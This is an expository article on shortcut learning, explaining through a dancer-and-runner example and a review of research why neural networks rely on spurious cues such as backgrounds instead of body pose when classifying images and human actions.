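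Bell and Wang also discuss the tench photographs, and they attribute part of the problem to the list of labels. ImageNet's thousand classes include "tench", "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but neither "angler" nor "person". A photograph of a man holding a tench therefore has to be labelled "tench", and everything else in it is treated as background. If the list had included "angler", the fingers would have been a good feature to learn for that class.

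## Why gradient descent learns the easy feature first

Fingers help a network recognise photographs of tench, but a network that had learned the shape of the fish would not need them. When a core feature predicts the label perfectly, a network can minimise the loss without using any spurious features, yet trained networks often use them anyway. The explanation must lie in the path gradient descent takes from its random starting point.

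### How one cue uses up the error

Take a version of the dancer and runner collection in which every dancer is on a stage, no runner is, and the configuration of the whole body also settles the label. Imagine that the network has already condensed each photograph into two numbers. The stage score is +3 with a stage and −3 without one, because a stage fills much of the picture and is easy to pick up. The body score is only +1 for a dancing body and −1 for a running one. The network outputs the log odds of "dancer",

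$$z = w_s \cdot \text{stage} + w_b \cdot \text{body},$$

and both weights start at zero.

With cross-entropy loss, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its feature's score times the remaining error, which is one minus the probability given to the correct label. The error starts at 0.5, so the gradient's magnitude is 1.5 for the stage weight and 0.5 for the body weight. The stage weight therefore grows three times as fast. Since the stage score is also three times as large, the stage contributes nine times as much to the output.

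| Log odds of the correct label | From the stage | From the body | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.007 |

By the last row, the network classifies every training photograph correctly with 99.3% confidence, and the gradient on the body weight has fallen to about a seventieth of what it was. If the network is then shown someone dancing in the street, the missing stage contributes −4.5 and the body +0.5, so the probability of "dancer" is 0.018. If the body had been the only cue, the same amount of training would have raised its contribution to +2.6, and the probability would be 0.93. The body score was equally informative in both cases, but the stage cue removed most of the error that would have increased the body weight.

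More training of the same kind does not help, because the two contributions keep their ratio of nine to one. In a real network the harder feature is probably at a bigger disadvantage, because the network has to build its own body score over several layers, and those layers also learn only from the remaining error. But real collections usually contain a few dancers in the street. A network that relies on the stage gets them wrong, and those errors keep increasing the weight on the body score.

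### Networks that used only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that gradient descent's preference for simple functions causes failures. Researchers had previously seen this preference as a strength, since it might explain why large networks do more than memorise their training data. The paper measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. For example, a boundary with one straight piece can separate white swans from bears by colour, with errors only on polar bears. Shape would be more accurate but needs a more complicated boundary.

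In one experiment, each image consisted of a handwritten digit above a small colour photograph. A zero always appeared above a car, and a one above a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify these images with 100% accuracy. Shuffling the digits between images, which broke their link with the label, reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling the vehicles instead had no effect, although a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

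The preference can persist even when it lowers accuracy. Shah and colleagues built a synthetic dataset in which one simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time, while every other feature predicted it perfectly but needed a boundary with six pieces. Small networks scored about 95% on test data, and about 50% once the researchers shuffled the simple feature. The same kinds of network reached 100% when trained without the simple feature. The original networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on their training data, so they had fitted most of the examples that the simple feature gets wrong, apparently by memorising them. Memorising an example removes the error that would otherwise push the network to learn a better feature.

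The researchers designed these datasets to make the contrast as sharp as possible, and the features of ordinary photographs aren't split into separate halves of the image. But *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024), from a different group, also reports a similar result with digits stacked on photographs. It describes the network as effectively forgetting all other features when the simple ones are enough to fit the training set.

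If networks rely on whichever feature is easier to learn, a spurious feature that is harder than the core feature should do no harm. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) also used stacked images to test this in *Beyond Distribution Shift*. The core feature was a picture of a coat or a dress. The spurious feature above it was either a digit or a photograph of a plane or a car, and both kinds predicted the label perfectly during training. They measured difficulty by the earliest layer after which a simple classifier working on the network's internal values no longer changed its answer. On average, this was layer 2.2 for digits, 3.9 for clothes and 6.8 for planes and cars.

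After training, the researchers blanked out the spurious half. The network trained with planes and cars still classified 98.95% of the clothes correctly, while the one trained with digits classified 50.75% correctly, no better than guessing. The result was less clear when a small white patch served as the spurious feature for digits. Accuracy without the patch averaged 69%, with a spread of about 20 points over four runs. Murali and colleagues therefore call a spurious feature harmful only if it makes the label easier to predict for that particular network. The same feature can harm one network but not another, as with location in the pictures of stars and moons.

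### Predictivity and availability

In these experiments the simple feature usually predicted the label as well as the complex one did, and "simple" covered several properties at once, including size, contrast and the shape of the boundary. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varies a feature's predictivity and availability separately. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is whatever makes a network more likely to use the feature than its predictivity alone would justify. Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) had earlier developed a theory of how a network trained to minimise cross-entropy can learn some predictive features but not others, but Hermann and colleagues point out that the theory's measure of a feature's strength combined predictivity and availability.

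Their synthetic data start from two hidden numbers for each example, a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. Each follows a normal distribution with a positive average in one class and an equal negative average in the other. The sign of a feature is thus a guess at the label $y$, which is +1 or −1, and predictivity is the probability that the guess is right:

$$\rho_i = P(y = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)).$$

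The core feature always had a predictivity of 0.9, and the shortcut's was never higher. The network did not see these two numbers directly. It saw a list of 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_s u_s z_s + \alpha_c u_c z_c,$$

where $u_s$ and $u_c$ are random directions and the factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how strongly each feature shows up in the input. The ratio $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$ is the main measure of availability. In other runs the researchers hid the core feature behind layers of random nonlinear functions, which makes it harder to recover without making it weaker.

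Using the shortcut isn't always a mistake here, since it carries some information that the core feature lacks. With a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, the best rule weights the shortcut about 40% as heavily as the core feature. The researchers therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier. They tested both on an even grid of 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$, and measured how much more closely the decisions followed the sign of the shortcut than that of the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's, so it is zero for a network that uses both features optimally.

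When the two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. In an illustrative case, the bias was 0.53 out of a maximum of 1. Adding layers made the bias worse.

The most informative comparison was between networks with a single hidden layer. The bias appeared when the hidden units applied a nonlinear function, but there was little bias when they only added up their inputs, which made the whole network linear. The two nonlinear functions were ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and the S-shaped tanh.

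The model in the example with the stage and body scores was linear, yet it still came to rely much more on the stage. Both of its cues were perfect, so many combinations of weights classified every photograph correctly, and the scale of the scores determined which one gradient descent reached. In this experiment, by contrast, the features were imperfect and the networks minimised squared error. Under those conditions a linear network has a single best set of predictions, and rescaling a feature changes only the weight needed to produce them. In a network with a nonlinear layer, rescaling can also change the predictions.

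Hermann and colleagues also derived the contrast mathematically. They approximated a very wide network with one hidden layer by a kernel method, a simpler model whose behaviour they could write down exactly, and calculated how its predictions respond when one feature becomes slightly more available. In the linear network the response is the same for both features, whatever their scales, but in the ReLU network it differs, and if the features are equally predictive, the more available one always has more influence. A less available feature can still have more influence if it is sufficiently more predictive. The mathematical argument is weaker support than the experiments, because the two responses differ only from the ninth derivative onwards, and the proof needs a polynomial approximation of the kernel and data that cluster tightly around their averages. It hardly justifies their claim that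 the bias is "inevitable" for nonlinear networks in general.

In images, a natural form of availability is the number of pixels a feature covers. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on images of a circle and a square, using the colour of each shape as a feature. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even though it was the worse guide to the label. A stage behind a dancer covers far more of a photograph than her arms do, so this result suggests that a network would favour the stage even if her arms were a somewhat more reliable guide.

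The researchers found the same pattern in Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of land birds and water birds onto land and water backgrounds. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. They partly reversed this effect, without changing how well the bird or the background predicted the label, by enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey. Each change made the network rely more on the bird.

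### A theorem about a core feature that combines two cues

Experiments like these don't show whether a better network or more data would have fixed the problem. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) answers this for one small case by proving what an ordinary nonlinear network learns during training.

Their core feature is "exclusive or", usually written XOR, which is true when exactly one of two things is true. In terms of the running example, say that dancers always have exactly one arm up, while runners have both up or both down. The left arm alone then gives no information about the label, and neither does the right arm, but together they determine it. Add a stage, which matches the label in all but a small share $\lambda$ of the examples, and a large number of irrelevant details that vary at random. Each example is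 a list of $d$ entries, all +1 or −1:

$$y = -x_1 x_2, \qquad P(x_3 = y) = 1-\lambda.$$

The entries $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the arms, $x_3$ is the stage, and the other $d-3$ are noise. Examples where the stage matches the label form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and an output layer. Both layers train at the same time on the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. Training uses minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a random batch of examples. In this version, every batch consists of new examples.

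An earlier analysis by Margalit Glasgow had shown that such a network can learn XOR from about $d$ examples, multiplied by some power of $\log d$, when there is no spurious feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that with roughly the same number of examples and a strong enough spurious feature, the network ends up with

$$\text{majority accuracy} \ge 1-d^{-C}, \qquad \text{minority accuracy} \le d^{-C},$$

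with probability at least $1-d^{-C}$, where $C$ is a large constant. As $d$ increases, the error rate therefore approaches 0% on the majority and 100% on the minority. The network isn't guessing about a dancer without a stage. It calls her a runner almost every time, although her arms settle the question and the network has enough capacity and data to learn that.

In the proof, a small increase in the weight on the stage lowers the loss from the start, because the stage is correlated with the label. Changing the weight on one arm alone barely affects the loss, since one arm is uncorrelated with the label. Only units that happen to respond to a suitable combination of the two arms are pushed towards XOR. Both features then grow by a similar percentage at each step, but the stage has a head start of a factor of about $\sqrt d$.

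At first, the XOR feature only lags behind. Once the stage dominates the output, the network classifies the majority examples correctly and confidently, so they contribute little error. The XOR feature's growth rate is then multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially as this confidence increases. Most of training happens in this second phase.

The theorem requires the share of exceptions to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so the share must shrink towards zero as the inputs get larger. It therefore does not cover a collection in which a fixed 5% of dancers have no stage. It also applies only to two-layer networks, entries of +1 and −1, large batches, small learning rates and a single spurious feature competing with a single core feature. It does not prove that the core feature would never emerge if training went on for much longer.

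For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar give a simplified calculation for one hidden unit. The stage stops growing when its contribution reaches $\ln((1-\lambda)/\lambda)$, which is the log odds that the stage is really worth. The exceptions still produce errors at that point, and the XOR feature grows at the rate

$$R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This rate is 0.28 with 5% exceptions, 0.09 with 1%, and 0.014 with 0.1%. The core feature eventually overtakes the shortcut, but this takes roughly twenty times as long with 0.1% exceptions as with 5%. Simulations with 100 inputs are broadly consistent with this. With enough exceptions, several hidden units switched to XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept the spurious feature.

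### Exceptions, learning rate and weight decay

The number of exceptions matters in photographs as well. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, put coloured borders around the pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained networks on these pictures and tested them on pictures with no border. When the border colour matched the category in half the training pictures, accuracy was 78.2%. It was 74.8% with an 80% match and 58.5% with a 95% match. With a perfect match it fell to 10.2%, about what guessing would give.

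Even a few exceptions make a noticeable difference. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) blended a digit that revealed the category into the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures at three-quarters strength. VGG-11, an older image network, had an error rate of 7.2% when the digits were random. It rose to 26.3% when one training picture in 16 had a random digit while the rest had digits that matched their category, and to 52.4% when only one in 128 had a random digit.

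How much a network learns from the exceptions in its training data depends on the learning rate, the size of the steps in gradient descent. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that larger steps made networks less dependent on spurious features in a range of datasets, including coloured digits with 2.5% exceptions and images combining a digit with a photograph, with 10% exceptions. The effect also appeared in a transformer, a newer type of network, trained on photographs of faces.

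The proposed explanation is that large steps quickly make the network's outputs more extreme, so it misclassifies the exceptions with high confidence, which the cross-entropy loss penalises heavily. Suppose that 2.5% of the photographs are exceptions and the network relies only on the stage. If it gives log odds of 2 in favour of the label predicted from the stage, the exceptions account for 30% of the total loss. At log odds of 6, they account for 98%. Training then proceeds almost as if the collection contained only exceptions, and the network has to find a feature that classifies them correctly. With small steps, in this account, the network keeps relying on the stage and memorises the exceptions one by one.

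The evidence for this mechanism is reasonably good. Among networks trained at different learning rates, accuracy on balanced test data rose closely in line with the largest share of the loss that the exceptions reached during training. But most of the paper's charts rescale each quantity to its own range, so they show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. Barsbey and colleagues also had to stop raising the learning rate when training became unstable.

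Shah's team, by contrast, had searched over learning rates and found no setting that helped. The two results may be compatible. In the 2020 dataset, the examples that the simple feature got wrong all lay close to its decision boundary, where a network relying on that feature would have low confidence, so they could not produce the large losses that this explanation requires. A photograph of a dancer in the street could produce a large loss, because it lacks a stage as clearly as a photograph of a runner does, and a network relying on the stage would confidently misclassify it.

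Batch size seems to have a similar effect. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on coloured digits and found that they relied mainly on colour early in training and on the digit's shape only later. Smaller batches, which make each step noisier, reduced the reliance on colour. Adding random noise to the images increased it, although the noise was unrelated to the label. Their theory predicts that full-batch gradient descent favours the shortcut and minibatch SGD favours the core feature, but it assumes that the network already contains a separate part for each. This prediction is in tension with the XOR theorem, in which minibatch SGD learns the shortcut. However, the theorem uses batches larger than $d$, so its steps are much less noisy than those of typical small-batch training.

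Training time and regularisation, the practice of penalising complicated solutions, are harder to assess. Truong and Truong propose that networks abandon shortcuts because of weight decay, a common form of regularisation that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They assume that a solution based on a shortcut needs larger weights than one based on core features. If each step shrinks the squared size of the weights by a fraction $\eta\delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ the strength of the decay, then moving from the shortcut's size $V_{\text{sc}}$ to the smaller size $V_{\text{st}}$ takes about

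$$T \approx \frac{1}{\eta\delta}\ln\frac{V_{\text{sc}}}{V_{\text{st}}}$$

steps. Weak decay should therefore leave the shortcut in place, moderate decay should remove it after a delay, and strong decay should prevent the network from learning much at all.

The paper's results support only the last of these predictions. With coloured borders that matched 95% of the time, accuracy on pictures without borders was 58% to 69% with weak decay, 55% to 58% with moderate decay, and 26% to 44% with strong decay. The delay did not vary with the strength of the decay as the formula requires. On Waterbirds the weights shrank as expected, but the network did not switch to the core feature. The paper's main assumption is also inconsistent, because the shortcut is defined as the solution with larger weights but treated as the one with smaller weights to explain why training finds it first. The border experiments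 are good evidence that exceptions matter, but they give little reason to expect weight decay to remove a shortcut.

### Which layers take up the shortcut

An image network's first layers respond to edges and colours, and its later layers respond to larger structures. Murali's team found that easily learned features tend to appear in the early layers, where the team could detect them within two epochs, or passes through the training data. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested more directly how much of the damage from shortcuts comes from each part of a network.

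The researchers divided networks into six blocks of layers and trained them in pairs. One network trained on "clean" data, in which the spurious feature was random, and its partner trained on the same pictures with the spurious feature tied to the label. In some runs the partners shared their early blocks, which trained on only one of the two datasets, while the later blocks trained on the other. All tests used clean data. If later blocks trained on spurious data do worse on top of spurious early blocks than clean ones, the early blocks must have made the spurious feature easier to use, which the researchers call encoding. If later blocks do badly on top of spurious early blocks even when they train on clean data, the early blocks must have lost information about the core feature, which the researchers call forgetting.

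On Waterbirds with few exceptions to the correlation, ResNet-18's error rate rose from 2.1% to 18.2%. The table breaks down that increase by block, from input to output.

| Block | Share of encoding | Share of forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 35.4% | 28.6% |
| 6 (final layer) | 0.4% | 67.0% |

Encoding builds up gradually through the network and is almost complete before the final layer. Forgetting occurs mostly in the final layer, which accounted for between 67% and 88% of it across four types of network and three datasets, with few exceptions. When only the final layer of this ResNet-18 learned from clean data, about two thirds of the extra error disappeared, so the earlier blocks must have kept much of what they needed to recognise the birds. These networks had trained on ImageNet before the experiment,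 which may be why so much survived. The networks in the 2020 experiments started from random weights and may never have learned the harder feature.

Where the networks encoded a shortcut depended on the kind of shortcut. For a digit in the corner of the picture, the one transformer in the study did 80% of its encoding in the second and third blocks. For photographs of faces in which hair colour correlated with gender, every network did about 60% of its encoding in the fifth block. No single block accounted for the whole effect in any experiment. The researchers conclude that methods that freeze certain layers, or give them their own learning rates, would have to suit the dataset and network.

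## What networks use when they classify human actions

Around 2017, Léon Bottou, who co-wrote *Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked with a colleague on a system to recognise whether someone in a photograph was making a phone call. It did well on test data. But he recalls in NEC's *From the Frontline of the Research on Machine Learning in the US* (2019) that it classified a photograph as showing a phone call whenever a phone was close to a person, even if the phone was lying on a desk.

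Bottou calls this rule statistically correct. In photographs on the internet, a person near a phone is usually making a call. He thinks this is probably because a call makes a better picture. A photographer who waits for dancers to raise their arms distorts a collection in the same way. Suppose people near a phone are on a call 5% of the time, but a picture of them is 100 times as likely to be published if it shows a call. Then 84% of the published pictures of people near phones show calls.

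People making calls usually hold the phone to an ear, as the photographs showed, but the system could score well without using this cue. The dancer and runner example relies on the assumption that a network would at least detect raised arms, but Bottou's experience suggests that a network might hardly use the limbs at all.

### Removing the body or the background

One way to test what a network uses to classify human actions is to remove either the person or everything else from the images. In *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks*, Aglinskas and Anzellotti (2025) did this with HAA500, a set of 20 videos for each of 500 human actions. They used software to trace the person's outline in every frame, and kept only videos that showed one person and had no obvious tracing errors. They then dropped actions with fewer than 15 usable videos, which left 109,089 frames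 of 121 actions.

The researchers made two altered versions of each frame. The body-only version shows the person against black. For the background-only version, software removed the person and filled the gap with invented background. A person-shaped gap would have revealed the pose, so they merged the outlines from all frames of a video, enlarged the result, and filled that same area in every frame.

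The standard network was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, trained on the original frames. For comparison, 28 people recruited online watched one video of each of 50 actions, in all three versions, and chose each time from five answers, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers tested the network on the same 50 actions with the same answer choices, averaging its outputs over all the frames of each video.

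| | Whole frame | Background only | Body only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 52.5% | 40% | 20% |
| People | 98% | 76% | 94% |

People's accuracy fell only about 4 points without the background and 22 without the body. The network kept most of its accuracy on backgrounds alone but did no better than chance on bodies alone. Aglinskas and Anzellotti suggest that it learned the background faster because the body covers little of the picture, an explanation that fits the experiments on availability.

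The 20% probably understates how much the network used the body. The network had never trained on pictures with a black background, and an unfamiliar kind of picture can lower a network's accuracy even when the cue it needs is still there. The background-only frames looked much more normal. The network was also weak. Choosing among all 121 actions from a single original frame, it was right 5.2% of the time, compared with 0.8% for guessing. The human score for bodies may be slightly too high, because everyone saw each video's background before the body.

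*Mimetics* (Weinzaepfel and Rogez, 2019) reports more mixed results from a much larger experiment on Kinetics, a collection with about 240,000 training videos of 400 actions. Weinzaepfel and Rogez covered either the people or everything around them, and trained and tested a video network on each version.

| Training videos | Tested on originals | Tested with people covered | Tested with surroundings covered |
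|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.5% | 38.7% | 45.7% |
| People covered | 65.7% | 63.9% | 41.8% |
| Surroundings covered | 65.8% | 45.7% | 65.3% |

A network trained with all people hidden correctly named the action in 65.7% of ordinary videos. Hiding the people during training improved accuracy on some actions, from 68.1% to 76.6% for "driving tractor" and from 62% to 72% for "long jump".

But the network trained on ordinary videos did better with the surroundings covered than with the people covered, so it must have used something in or near the people. Weinzaepfel and Rogez point out that this wasn't necessarily the body. They separated people from their surroundings with rectangles instead of outlines, so the rectangle around a skier still contained snow, and the one around a guitarist usually contained the guitar. Aglinskas and Anzellotti traced outlines, which removed the snow, and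 this may partly explain why their network did so much worse on bodies.

### A separate stream for the body

Aglinskas and Anzellotti also built a network that has to learn from the body. The human brain has regions that respond mainly to bodies and others mainly to scenes, and the researchers copied this division. Their network has two streams, each a ResNet-50. One receives only the body and the other only the background. Each stream produces a score for every action, and the network adds the two sets of scores to reach its answer.

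The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{body}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{background}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{combined}}.$$

The three parts are ordinary cross-entropy losses, computed from the body stream's output, the background stream's output, and the sum of the two. Unlike the stage in the earlier example, the background can't eliminate all the error, because it can reduce the combined loss but not $\mathcal{L}_{\text{body}}$. The body stream therefore keeps learning however well the background predicts the action.

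The two-stream network scored 66.25% on whole frames, 42.5% on backgrounds and 62.5% on bodies. The human participants also did better on bodies than on backgrounds. Adding optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next, raised the network's score to 75% on whole frames and 73.75% on bodies.

The two-stream network had trained on images of bodies against a black background and the standard network had not, so the jump from 20% to 62.5% is not a fair comparison. The gain on whole frames, from 52.5% to 66.25%, is better evidence that the standard network was missing something useful. The two-stream network's size doesn't explain this gain, since a standard network with optical flow also consisted of two ResNet-50s and reached only 57.5%. But the two-stream network had extra help, because the tracing software had already marked which pixels belonged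 to the person.

### Photographs matched in pairs

Bottou's system might have learned a better rule if its training photographs had included many people holding phones without calling anyone. Jacquot, Ying and Kreiman built photo collections with such counterexamples for drinking, reading and sitting in *Can Deep Learning Recognize Subtle Human Activities?* (2020). For each photograph of someone drinking from a cup, they took another of the same person in the same place, holding the same cup but not drinking. The two pictures might differ only in whether the cup contained water, where the person was looking, or the person's posture.

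Three people labelled every picture. Drinking meant having liquid in the mouth, reading meant looking at text, and sitting meant having the buttocks on a support. The researchers kept a picture only if all three people agreed on its label.

The researchers took about 15% of the pictures from the internet to measure how much easier those were to classify. They trained AlexNet, an older image network, to answer yes or no for each action, where guessing would be right half the time. Its accuracy on internet pictures was 68.2% for drinking, 75.7% for reading and 85.8% for sitting, compared with 63.3%, 47.7% and 62.9% on the researchers' own photographs. The internet pictures contained unintended cues. For example, babies appeared among the people drinking but not among those who weren't, and people who were sitting tended to be indoors.

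Matching the photographs had not removed every cue, since AlexNet still did better than chance on drinking and sitting. So the researchers discarded the pictures that were easiest for it to classify until its accuracy was close to 50%. They then tested several newer networks and a new group of people on the remaining pictures, between 2,100 and 2,600 for each action.

| | Drinking | Reading | Sitting |
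|---|---|---|---|
| Best image network | 61.7% | 56.7% | 66.1% |
| Best classifier using detected bodies and objects | 57.3% | 62.8% | 76.8% |
| People, after 0.8 seconds | 90.3% | 90.7% | 94.1% |

The middle row is the most relevant to the dancers. For these classifiers, Jacquot and colleagues first ran software that finds people and objects. The classifier that did best on reading used the coordinates of points on the body, such as the elbows, knees and eyes, together with the position of the text. The one that did best on sitting used the software's more detailed internal description of the person. For both actions, classifiers that used information about the body beat ordinary image networks. This information didn't help with drinking, perhaps because people's arms are in much the same place when they drink as when they merely hold a cup near their face.

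The measured gap between networks and people is probably somewhat too large, because the researchers removed the pictures that were easy for one network but not those that were easy for people. Many of the removed pictures are likely to be easy for other networks too. Even so, people who saw a picture for only a twentieth of a second were right at least 71.8% of the time on every action.

Later models still have trouble with this kind of test. *Learning to Deny* (Abdullah, Azad and Rawat, 2026) tested 20 multimodal language models, which take in video as well as text and answer in words. In the test videos, the people, objects and place all suggest an action that never happens. In some, little happens, as when a person is near a piano but doesn't play it. In others, people do something else in the same setting, such as dribbling and passing on a basketball court without dunking. The models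 had to choose from 11 descriptions of each video, including the suggested action and "None".

When the action took place, most models were right more than 90% of the time. When it didn't, the best model was right 51.5% of the time, and most scored between 20% and 35%. When shown a person holding a marker in front of a whiteboard, models classified the action as writing on the whiteboard. This is the same mistake as in Bottou's phone call example from nearly a decade earlier, even though these models had video of the hand throughout.

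In one model family, Qwen2.5-VL, the score rose from 25.1% with 7 billion parameters to 45.7% with 72 billion. Reasoning in writing before answering had no consistent effect. It raised one model's score from 34.1% to 40.4%, but the reasoning version of another model scored 20.9%, while the ordinary version scored 29.6%.

Some of these errors may come from the wording of the questions more than from the models' vision. Abdullah and colleagues note that such models tend to accept whatever a question suggests, and every question about a missing action offered that action as a possible answer. Most of the models were also small and publicly downloadable, so the scores don't show how well the strongest models would do.

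### People in the wrong place

Another test reverses the matched pairs by keeping the action the same and changing the setting, as in the title of *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (Choi, Gao and colleagues, 2019). Choi and colleagues first measured how well the setting alone predicts the action. They took a network trained to recognise kinds of places, left it unchanged, and trained a simple classifier on its output to name the actions in UCF-101, a standard collection of 101 actions. The classifier was right 59.7% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

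They then added two penalties to the training loss of an action network. One applied when another classifier could identify the type of place from the network's features, and the other applied when the network gave a confident answer with the people in the video blocked out. As a result, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the place from the features fell from 29.7% to 2.9%.

The researchers retrained the network on other collections to see whether this had helped. Accuracy rose only from 83.5% to 84.5% on UCF-101, but from 18% to 20.5% on Diving48, a collection of 48 kinds of dive filmed in similar surroundings. This makes sense, because the setting is a good cue for most of UCF-101, while a pool gives no clue to which dive is taking place. The gains were generally larger where the setting was less informative, although this pattern is based on only three collections.

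Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, tested models on videos of a person performing one action against the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. Choosing from all 400 Kinetics actions, a standard video network named the person's action 11.7% of the time and the action that goes with the background 26.2% of the time. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, saw only one frame of each video. It named the person's action 4.3% of the time and the background's 15.1%.

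Newer models did better, but they still chose the action suggested by the background more often than the one the person was performing. InternVL3, a language model that accepts video, had to choose from five answers. With 8 billion parameters, it chose the person's action 40.3% of the time and the background's 48.8%. With 78 billion, it chose the person's action 45.7% of the time, but still chose the background's 48.4%. Showing the model more frames from each video also reduced the background errors.

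Some backgrounds misled CLIP much more than others. It answered "presenting weather forecast" for 89% of the videos with a weather forecast behind the person, and "ice skating" for 69% of those with an ice rink. With a background from a ballet video, it never answered "dancing ballet". Zhou and colleagues explain that a background has little influence when it fits many actions. People also sing, act and give speeches on a stage, so a stage is weak evidence of ballet when there are 400 possible answers. It would be very strong evidence of a dancer if the only possible answers were "dancer" and "runner".

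Zhou and colleagues also gave a network only the people, cut out of their backgrounds. On a collection of these mismatched videos, its accuracy on the person's action rose from 9.6% to 23.3%, and it named the background's action 2.1% of the time, down from 23.4%. But its accuracy on ordinary videos fell from 49.9% to 23.5%. A network with one branch for the whole video and another for the cut-out people reached 52.2% on ordinary videos and 12.8% on the mismatched ones. That is a much smaller improvement than Aglinskas and Anzellotti found. One possible reason is that these branches merge halfway through the network, so the branch for people doesn't have to name the action by itself.

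Mimed actions lack the usual objects and setting. Weinzaepfel and Rogez collected 713 clips of people miming 50 of the Kinetics actions. The standard video network classified 8.6% of the clips correctly. A small network given only features from pose-detection software classified 14.2% correctly, even though its accuracy on ordinary Kinetics videos was 32.8%, less than half the standard network's.

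Which network did better depended on the size of the object the mime was pretending to use. For actions that normally involve a large object, such as a guitar, the standard network scored 6.7% and the pose network 17.5%. For actions with a small object or none, the standard network did better, with 11.2% against 9.0%. Weinzaepfel and Rogez found that for actions such as brushing teeth and smoking, the standard network relied mostly on the face and hands. In the training videos, the toothbrush or cigarette is often too small to see or hidden by a hand. The standard network seems to learn to use the body when there is no easier cue in the picture.

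Language models that accept video are also poor at recognizing mimed actions. In *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) recorded the movements of two actors and used them to animate a computer-generated figure, so they could change the background without changing the movement. People chose the right action from four answers 99.6% of the time. The best of six models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 52.3% with a blank background. A background that suited the action, such as a basketball court behind someone miming a shot, raised its score to 68.6%, and one that didn't lowered it to 37.2%. People scored at least 98.5% with every background.

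Gemini often described the movement incorrectly when asked to do so before naming the action. With a blank background, its descriptions were only partly correct 54% of the time and completely wrong 16% of the time. With a concert hall behind the figure, it mistook climbing for conducting an orchestra. The animation may also have contributed to these errors, because the models had probably trained mostly on real footage. GPT-4o Mini improved from 41.9% to 74.4% after seeing three solved examples, so it must have been able to recognise more of these movements than it did at first.

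The correlation between place and action can lead a model to infer the wrong action from a place, or the wrong place from an action. *MASH-VLM* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes language models that reported skiing when shown an empty snow-covered mountain. Given a video of people boxing in a library, the models recognised the boxing but described the library as a boxing ring. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (2026), a survey of such errors, distinguishes actions invented because of an object from events invented because of a background. Bottou's phone calls are an example of the first kind, and the skiing is an example of the second.

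### What a still photograph leaves out

Recognising dancing by the body is also difficult because dancing is movement and a photograph records only one moment of it. To measure how much this matters, Castro, Hickson and colleagues collected 1,000 ten-second videos of ten dance styles for *Let's Dance* (2018). Four of the styles, the foxtrot, quickstep, tango and waltz, are usually danced in a ballroom, so a network can't tell them apart by the room.

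A network that classified dance videos by majority vote over single frames was right 56.4% of the time. A similar method scored 72.8% on UCF-101, although that collection has ten times as many categories. Adding optical flow raised accuracy on the dance videos to 68.9%. The best network combined images, optical flow and drawings of the dancers' skeletons over 16 frames, or about half a second, and reached 71.6%.

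Skeletons alone, also over half a second, gave 57.1%, about as good as the single frames, even though skeletons show no clothes, faces or rooms. This suggests that limb movement carries as much information about dance style as everything visible in a still picture. However, Castro, Hickson and colleagues acknowledge that the network probably relied heavily on the number of skeletons. Square dances usually involve eight people and a tango two, so a network could learn to count dancers without learning how they move.

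A network trained on video may not learn to use movement if it can classify actions without it. The models that detected the action of writing on a whiteboard when nobody touched the board were given the whole video. A network trained on photographs can't learn how a dancer moves. At best it can learn which positions dancers pass through more often than runners do.

### Raised arms in the dancer and runner photographs

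In the original photographs, the stage was a slightly more reliable cue than the arms, so a network trained on them would probably rely mainly on the stage and might use the arms very little. The network might have trouble telling dancers from runners if someone cut them out of their photographs and pasted them onto a black background.

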